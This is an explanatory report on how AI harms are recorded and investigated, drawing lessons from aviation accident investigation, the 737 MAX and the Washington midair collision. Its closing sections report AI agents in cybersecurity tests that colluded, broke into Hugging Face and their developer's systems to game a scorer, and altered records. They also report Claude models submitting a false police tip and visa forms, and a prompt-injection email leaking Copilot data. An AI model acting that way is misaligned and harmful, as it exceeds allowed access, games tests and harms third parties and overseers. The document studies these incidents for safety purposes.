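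Allmendinger and colleagues examined a larger sample of 1,901 incidents and checked only whether the company had mentioned that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. For half of the incidents, it had not. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. They had reported fewer than 2% of the specific incidents. One explanation, from McGregor, is that a victim's lawyers would want a frank internal account of how the product hurt their client, so a company that investigates carefully may be creating evidence against itself.

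Companies do not notice everything either. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied faults in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. These were engineering faults in services that their operators were watching. Automated monitors would probably do worse at detecting harms that appear only in a user's life, such as those from following bad medical advice at home.

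### Sorting AI harms by frequency and legibility

The databases cannot supply incident rates, so the ratings below are judgements based on the recorded incidents and what is known about each kind of harm. These ratings sort the harms only roughly.

| Kind of harm | Frequency | Legibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | High | High for the harm, lower for the tool used | Recorded cases |
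| Fraud using AI | High | High for the loss, lower for AI's part in it | Recorded cases |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Moderate, apparently rising | High for the system's owner, low for outsiders | Recorded cases |
| Chatbot use and self-harm | Unknown | Low, because the background harm is common | Recorded cases with disputed causes |
| Biased automated decisions | Probably high | Low without access to many decisions | Recorded cases, often found late |
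| Gradual effects on beliefs or skills | Possibly very high | Very low | Few recorded cases, mostly conjecture |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Very low so far | High for an outbreak, low for AI's part in it | Forecasts |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Very low so far | Uncertain | Forecasts, with minor failures as possible precursors |

Sexual deepfakes come closest to the thalidomide pattern. A realistic nude image of a schoolgirl who never posed for one has few possible explanations, and the victim usually learns of it when others share it. Eleven of the 109 AIID entries that Atherton sorted concerned sexual images or harassment. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded a case at a school in Bologna, where police searched pupils' devices after someone used AI to turn photographs of girls into pornography.

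Synthetic-media scams were the largest group in Atherton's batch, with 22 entries. A man in Ohio authorised $20,000 in charges after watching a video in which Elton John seemed to speak to him. Victims of fraud notice the missing money, but they may never learn whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, let alone which company's software produced it. In one near miss, staff at a bank in Taiwan worked with the police to stop an 81-year-old man from paying a romance scammer after they recognised the photographs as AI-generated.

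AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, leave clearer traces. Atherton lists an agent that deleted a company's main database while working on a test version, and another that deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The owner discovers such a loss quickly and can often find the command that caused it in the agent's logs, but outsiders learn of it only if someone tells them. According to the OECD's monitor, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australian Medicare data in June 2026, and late disclosure made the harm worse.

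### Chatbots and self-harm

Several families have sued AI companies after relatives who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. One lawsuit, which Atherton summarises, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised suicide to a man in Colorado before his death in November 2025. The company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, but a settlement does not establish what caused the death.

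The strongest evidence in these cases is the conversation itself. Doctors could not see Vioxx acting on a patient's heart, but investigators can read what a chatbot wrote and when. If it discouraged someone from seeking help hours before their death, that is good evidence that the product behaved dangerously, but weaker evidence that the person would otherwise have lived, because people who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. News reports and lawsuits also come from conversations that ended badly, so no database includes the people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.

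Numbers can't show how an AI product affects its users without a comparison. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows that ChatGPT reaches many people in danger, but not whether it makes them safer or less safe.

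A small effect of chatbots on suicide would be hard to detect even in good data. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so among 100 million chatbot users with average risk, around 14,000 would die by suicide in a year if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, they would cause about 700 more deaths, which would be fewer than one in twenty of the suicides among users. Detecting that increase would take about 47 million people in each group, by the sample-size formula used for Vioxx. Larger effects in smaller groups, such as teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day, would be easier to find.

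Mengesha and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a user in the United States sought support. Their search of the AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two entries represented two cases, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all of them from three entries that each described many users. One of those three relied on a statement by OpenAI. A single company's decision to publish a figure can thus change the apparent scale of a harm by a factor of thousands.

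Counting dangerous replies also gives regulators something to correct before anyone establishes whether those replies cause deaths. Three of the 12 entries were safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and a developer can repeat such a test after each change to its model. Finding out whether fewer people die is harder. If a developer introduced a new safeguard for some users before others, researchers could compare the two groups, but they would need the developer's usage records and a way to link them to health records.

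### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and the officials did not learn why it had selected a family.

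Each family saw only its own demand for repayment. Detecting discrimination required comparing the scores and nationalities of many applicants, and only the Dutch tax authority had that data. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of parents, and journalists then pursued the story. The data protection authority published its finding of discrimination in July 2020, seven years after the model came into use. The government resigned in January 2021.

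The harm was frequent enough to provide ample evidence at any time in those seven years. Even afterwards, it was hard to separate the model's effect from other causes. Wrongful accusations had begun before 2013, and the authority's harsh interpretation of the law, not the software, turned small errors into ruinous debts. Other automated decisions are easier to challenge one at a time. Atherton lists the case of a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota after a reported facial-recognition error. A mistaken identity can be disproved without seeing anyone else's file.

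### Harms with few recorded cases or none

Gradual effects on beliefs or skills could be the most widespread harm in the table and the hardest to establish. If students who rely on AI write worse after five years, there will be no specific date to report, and there may be few non-users left to compare them with. Such a harm may be recorded only when it leads to a court case, which can be dated. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor listed as an incident a reported settlement of about $3 billion between YouTube and American school districts. The districts claimed that YouTube's recommendation system had caused addiction and harmed students' mental health over a long period.

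The last two rows are based on forecasts. Atherton's 109 entries include no AI-assisted biological attack and no case in which people permanently lost the ability to stop or correct an AI system. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, since a danger that arises only with more capable models would not appear in a record of earlier ones. An outbreak would be highly visible, but investigators might never find out that a chatbot had helped the attacker. Loss of control might be obvious, but it might be hard to recognise if the system concealed what it was doing.

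The recorded failures of AI agents may be precursors of a more serious loss of control, depending on why they happened. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood an instruction may have little in common with one that deletes it while working around its operator's attempts to stop it. A news report of the deletion seldom contains enough detail to tell whether the agent misunderstood its operator or evaded them.

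## Investigating accidents and collecting near misses: aviation

When an airliner crashes, investigators take charge of the wreckage, read the flight recorders and publish what they find, so nobody has to work out the cause from news reports. Pilots and controllers also report mistakes that ended safely. Few industries learn from incidents so routinely, and flying has become far safer. But in two recent cases, officials failed to act in time on strong evidence of a danger, and people died.

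### From the wreckage to a binding order

The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Its investigators have legal authority to impound and test wreckage, and they recover two recorders built to survive a crash. One records data on the aircraft's movements and controls, and the other the sounds in the cockpit.

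Recorders can provide evidence that no surviving witness could. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller had told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that its crew never received the words "pass behind", because one of them had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked that part of the transmission. NTSB chairwoman Homendy presented this and much other evidence to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

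The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. According to the NTSB, Congress made it independent because it often has to investigate whether a government agency helped to cause an accident. In the Washington case, the first cause listed in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* is the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The report then lists the helicopter crew, the overloaded control tower and the Army, whereas an agency investigating itself might not have looked beyond the crew.

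Investigators also need help from people who know how the aircraft works. Through its "party system", the NTSB brings in specialists from manufacturers, airlines and unions to gather technical facts. The manufacturers and airlines may later be sued over the same crash, so they have a reason to shift suspicion onto others. NTSB staff therefore supervise the specialists' work, and only the board's five members, whom the president appoints, judge what led to the accident (the "probable cause"). RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study that an NTSB chairman requested, recommended strengthening the party system.

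The board then recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. The Department of Transportation has to answer within 90 days and may refuse. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require tour flights in busy areas to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate.

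Only the FAA can compel a change, usually by issuing an airworthiness directive. A directive is a legal order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a given type, or to operate it differently, and nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply. In the learning loop, a directive is the fifth step, correction. The sixth step is the general rule, which the FAA makes by changing the standards that future designs must meet.

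### Why Annex 13 investigations exclude blame

The international standards for accident investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first published the annex in 1951. The annex lets the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft take part in the investigation. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the site and see the factual evidence, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, the lead investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If they need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

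Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Investigators depend for information on people who may have made mistakes. A mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read her statement has good reason to say little, and a manufacturer in the same position would send lawyers instead of engineers. Excluding blame also changes what investigators look for. A court may only need to find that a pilot broke a rule, but an investigator trying to prevent the next crash still has to ask why the pilot broke it and whether other pilots do the same.

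Courts and prosecutors can still pursue those responsible, but in separate proceedings. US law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so they have to prove the cause in other ways. This eases the problem McGregor described for AI companies, which risk creating evidence against themselves if they investigate a failure carefully.

Many countries do not meet the standards. IATA (2026) examined accidents from 2019 to 2023 and found that investigators had completed only 63% of the reports as required. The figure ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa. Without a report, airlines elsewhere may never learn what went wrong.

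### Near misses and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA states that airlines then had no way to share such experiences with one another. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, adds that United did report the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

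The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots who used it had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in April 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA still funds. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can all send in reports, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing them.

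People who report also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots need stronger protection than the doctors who filled in Yellow Cards, because pilots are often reporting on themselves, while the doctors were mostly reporting on somebody else's product.

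*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* records a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. The total passed one million in 2012 and had exceeded 1.3 million by May 2017 (NASA, 2017), which implies roughly 60,000 reports a year between those dates. NASA's analysts send alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, such as an airport with a confusing taxiway sign. They also publish a newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and a searchable public database. A pilot can therefore learn from a mistake made at another airline, which the TWA crew could not do.

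Once NASA has removed the names to keep reports confidential, investigators cannot go back to the reporter with further questions. And as with Yellow Cards, a rise in reports about one runway may mean only that more pilots have decided to write in.

### How much safer flying has become

Large American airlines had far fewer accidents per flight in the 1980s than in the 1950s. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, and TWA's fell from 19.4 to 1.6. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) reports these figures and shows a decline at all eleven airlines with data for both periods.

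The improvement has continued worldwide. IATA counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 38% in the rate. In 2025 there were 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. The five-year averages were six fatal accidents and 198 deaths, but numbers this small vary a lot from year to year. A crash in India and the Washington collision together accounted for 77% of the deaths in 2025.

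The best-known claim for organised learning concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of US government and industry bodies formed in the late 1990s. Its members studied past accidents, agreed on the most useful improvements and largely adopted them without waiting for new rules. The FAA reports that fatality risk on US commercial flights, which weights each fatal accident by the share of people on board who died, fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Without a comparable group of airlines that did not take part, nobody can say how much of the fall came from studying accidents.

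### Do airlines learn from accidents?

Haunschild and Sullivan compared US airlines to find out whether they learned more from events with varied causes or from the same failure repeated. They collected all 1,346 accidents and incidents that the NTSB had recorded for 310 airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance.

They measured variety with the formula

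H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One that resulted from two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one that resulted from a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Haunschild and Sullivan then tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. They gave recent events more weight and adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, the severity of past events and the experience of the whole industry.

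The number of past events mattered little. Each additional event was associated with a later rate about 0.04 lower, compared with an average of about 4, and in some versions of the analysis the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Variety mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Repeated failures of one kind reduced later failures of that kind only when each event had a single cause.

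An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had taken off without having ice removed from the plane, and a maintenance crew had left covers off two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline could have blamed the pilot for the first accident and the mechanics for the second, but because the two accidents had so little in common, it looked further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried both. Airlines whose past accidents had more varied causes also went on to have fewer pilot errors, which fits this explanation.

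Not every airline learned in this way. Airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft benefited most from variety in their own accidents. The largest airlines, which had mixed fleets, improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they had staff to study other airlines' accidents or faced more pressure from the FAA.

The study is decent evidence that airlines learn, but it cannot show that investigations caused the improvement. Investigators who look harder find more causes, so a record of varied causes may partly reflect careful investigation or a well-run airline. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should be wary of measuring learning by the number of incidents, since people may learn less from a hundred repeats of one failure than from a few different failures.

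### The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

The first steps of the learning loop went quickly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive with instructions for crews on how to respond, and on 3 December it completed an analysis of the remaining risk if the design was left uncorrected. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the FAA predicted as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Good Morning America puts that life at about 45 years, which works out to up to one crash every three years.

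The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software pushed its nose down, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so.

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough. This defence has some basis, because the forecast of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would fix the aircraft, and Boeing was already working on new software. The FAA was betting that pilots who knew what to do would keep the aircraft safe until the software was ready.

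But the estimate was probably much too low. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If only 90 out of 100 did, ten times as many crews would fail, and the estimate would have been about 150 crashes. The actual crash rate was also much higher than the estimate implied. At a rate of one crash every three years for 4,800 aircraft, the fewer than 400 then in service would have had about one every 36 years, but they had two in less than five months.

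The FAA therefore had an alarming estimate of the risk, and the first crash strongly suggested that the true risk was higher. The loop failed at correction, because the directive changed only what pilots did and left the faulty design in use. Correcting the design was feasible, since Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

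A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 improvements to how the FAA estimates risk. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* notes that the FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the panel. The agency was less open about its own mistake than it expects airlines to be.

### The close calls before the Washington collision

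Helicopters near Reagan National Airport used a route along the east bank of the Potomac River, where they were supposed to stay below 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass only about 75 feet beneath an airliner landing on runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. On the night of the accident, the helicopter was flying too high, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

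The data had shown the danger for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial flights and 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters, or about 390 a month. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Radar data that the NTSB examined for two of the helicopter routes showed 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, including 348 within 500 feet, or about four a month.

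After a military helicopter and a passenger jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group told investigators that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for movement on the ground.

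Homendy gives several reasons why so much evidence led to little action. One FAA system designed to find risky encounters automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, largely because they checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how close the aircraft had come to colliding. The FAA had no standard measure for deciding when aircraft were too close.

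The information was also scattered. The airline whose plane crashed could not see the FAA's best data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme and did not monitor its own helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Helicopter pilots who set off collision alarms in airliners often did not know they had done so. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it found out.

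Finally, years of safe outcomes had made it seem normal for controllers to rely on helicopter pilots to spot airliners and stay clear of them. Controllers called their approach to heavy traffic "make it work". Managers took each encounter that ended safely as proof that the arrangement worked, when it could also have been a warning that it had nearly failed. Staff filed 520 confidential reports about problems at the airport between 2011 and 2023, but some told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

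On 11 March 2025, after the crash, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations, and three days later the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. The controllers had first proposed removing it about twelve years earlier. Aviation had done the difficult work of collecting the near misses, but no one had a duty to respond when they reached a certain number or severity.

### The conditions behind aviation's record

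Aviation's institutions work under conditions that similar institutions for AI might lack. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, so an investigator who finds a defect in one can expect to find it in the others while there is still time to fix them. Airlines also fly often enough for rare faults to show up. With 38.7 million flights a year, a fault that causes trouble once in a million flights would do so about 39 times a year. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model before its rarest failures recur.

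Every airliner carries recorders, and investigators have a legal right to the data on them. AI companies keep logs too, sometimes more detailed than any flight recorder's, but outsiders generally need the company's permission or a court order to read them. Crashes are also harder to miss or explain away than near misses. Officials overlooked thousands of close encounters between aircraft near Washington, all recorded in their databases, until a crash in the Potomac killed 67 people.

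Airlines also benefit from each other's safety. A crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines, and an airline that learns of a fault from a competitor may avoid a similar accident. Telling competitors about a cracked part or a misleading instruction reveals little of commercial value. AI companies have a similar interest in preventing a disaster that would discredit them all, but a full account of why a model failed could show competitors how to build a better one, or attackers how to make it fail again.

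## Reporting and investigating incidents caused by AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The breach is unusually well documented for an AI incident, but most public information about it comes from companies that published voluntarily and from three outsiders to whom OpenAI chose to give access.

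### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a given program using one particular flaw. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, but most ran on a research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied on an isolated environment without internet access to contain the agents, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

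Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in, and agents given one of these tasks often started looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

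The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

By OpenAI's account, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, its security team discovered the models' odd activity, while Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion on their own servers. The two teams then got in touch. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July, ten days after the attack began, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*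 (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' openness. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

The investigators' report, which Redwood Research also published, describes earlier signs inside OpenAI. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages. On 4 July their heavy use of the store caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. The company paused some tests, worked on the weakness that had given the agents administrator access and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new way of exchanging messages.

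OpenAI had a near miss, noticed it, investigated it and made a correction within about three days. The correction removed one way for the agents to misbehave but not their tendency to look for others. The FAA's first directive on the 737 MAX similarly left the design uncorrected. It is not known whether OpenAI's managers had enough evidence to see this at the time, because they did not let the outside investigators look into it.

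### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

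OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The questions covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, how extensive the security damage was, how well the company responded, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. In aviation investigations, such matters are often the main findings. The NTSB, for example, put a decision by the FAA first among the causes of the Washington collision.

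They had a lot of evidence on the questions they could ask. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had to go back for much of this. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly and produced 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates. To check the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The extra visits also corrected misunderstandings. On the third visit,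 the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one of the chief organisers. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Some obstacles would have remained even with more time. The investigators could not run the prototype behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators could read what these agents had done, but they could not rerun them under different conditions to see whether they did it again, as the engineer did with her new kettles. The agents had also altered some of the records, although every alteration the investigators found was small and obvious.

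Another difficulty was that a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators therefore delegated most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents made mistakes that went uncaught for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no case of lying but were not confident that they would have spotted one. They also thought that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI. This is probably right, and it suggests that later investigations will have the same weakness.

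OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted.

A less visible influence was the investigators' worry that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. NTSB investigators have less reason to worry about future invitations because the law gives them access to the wreckage.

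### Rogue agents or careless managers?

Commentators soon disagreed over whether the agents had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says the "gone rogue" account is convenient for OpenAI. She argues that the company neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the breach, and that talk of autonomous machines lets it escape responsibility while making its product look powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype of this kind leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

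Others think this misses what was new. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that OpenAI had removed some guardrails and may have botched the test environment, but still describes the event as a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) going rogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also uses the word "rogue", because no human knew of or approved the attack. It adds that the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company presumably could still have switched them off.

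The published evidence partly supports both sides. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway, which is hard to explain by a badly built test environment. However, OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks, many of them impossible, to tens of thousands of agents a few days after agents had taken over part of its internal systems. One of its researchers also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

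These explanations are compatible, just as a faulty sensor and a hurried maintenance crew can both contribute to a crash, but they point to different remedies. If the main problem is how the models tend to behave, developers need to change how they train the models. If the main problem is management, developers need better containment and someone with the authority to stop a test.

Outsiders are poorly placed to weigh the causes because they know much more about the agents than about the managers. Three people read, with help, more than a thousand records of what the agents did and thought, but no comparable evidence is public about the decision to restart on 7 July. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the breach a major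 warning shot (a limited incident that reveals a danger that could do much greater harm) and possibly the last one.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and by September it had searched 481 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article puts less blame on the models than on loosely controlled tests run with outside partners.

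A third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It covers milder behaviour, such as bypassing a fee to access data and submitting a form on a real website. Anthropic considered the practical effects minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose sites were involved.

One of the forms was a police tip. Anthropic had sent a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to randomly chosen web pages to invent and carry out example tasks. On the night of 18 July, the model landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a statement as a witness who had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions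 prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and that nobody noticed the tip until Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. The public disclosure came 11 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

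Claude models also filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered them, and that the company told the US government in early October. The first application had gone unreported for more than four months, and Anthropic could have prevented the other 19 if someone had spotted it in May.

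By the definition used for aviation, these were near misses. By luck, a spam filter that was not there to catch AI fabrications kept the false tip from detectives. The delays also show that an AI developer can hold a complete record of an incident that no one has read. A doctor who saw one malformed baby in 1960 did not know of the other cases, whereas Anthropic had a full written record of the false tip from the moment it happened. With such records, a developer can find an incident months later by searching for it, which few other industries can do, but until it searches it may know no more than the public.

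Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to the company in September to complain that it had not released the logs he had requested of the July incidents.

### What an investigator of an AI agent needs

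When an aircraft crashes, investigators know which objects to look for. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan try to draw up a similar list for AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They begin with the possible causes, which they divide into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the surrounding software that connects the model to its tools.
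- **Contextual factors** come from the particular occasion, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in the agent's behaviour. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

Incidents usually have more than one type of cause. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose confidential data. An attacker had written the email (a contextual factor), Copilot's filters had failed to catch it (a system factor), and the model either mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway (a cognitive error). Microsoft fixed the problem but did not say in its public notices which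 error the model made, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix addresses the cause.

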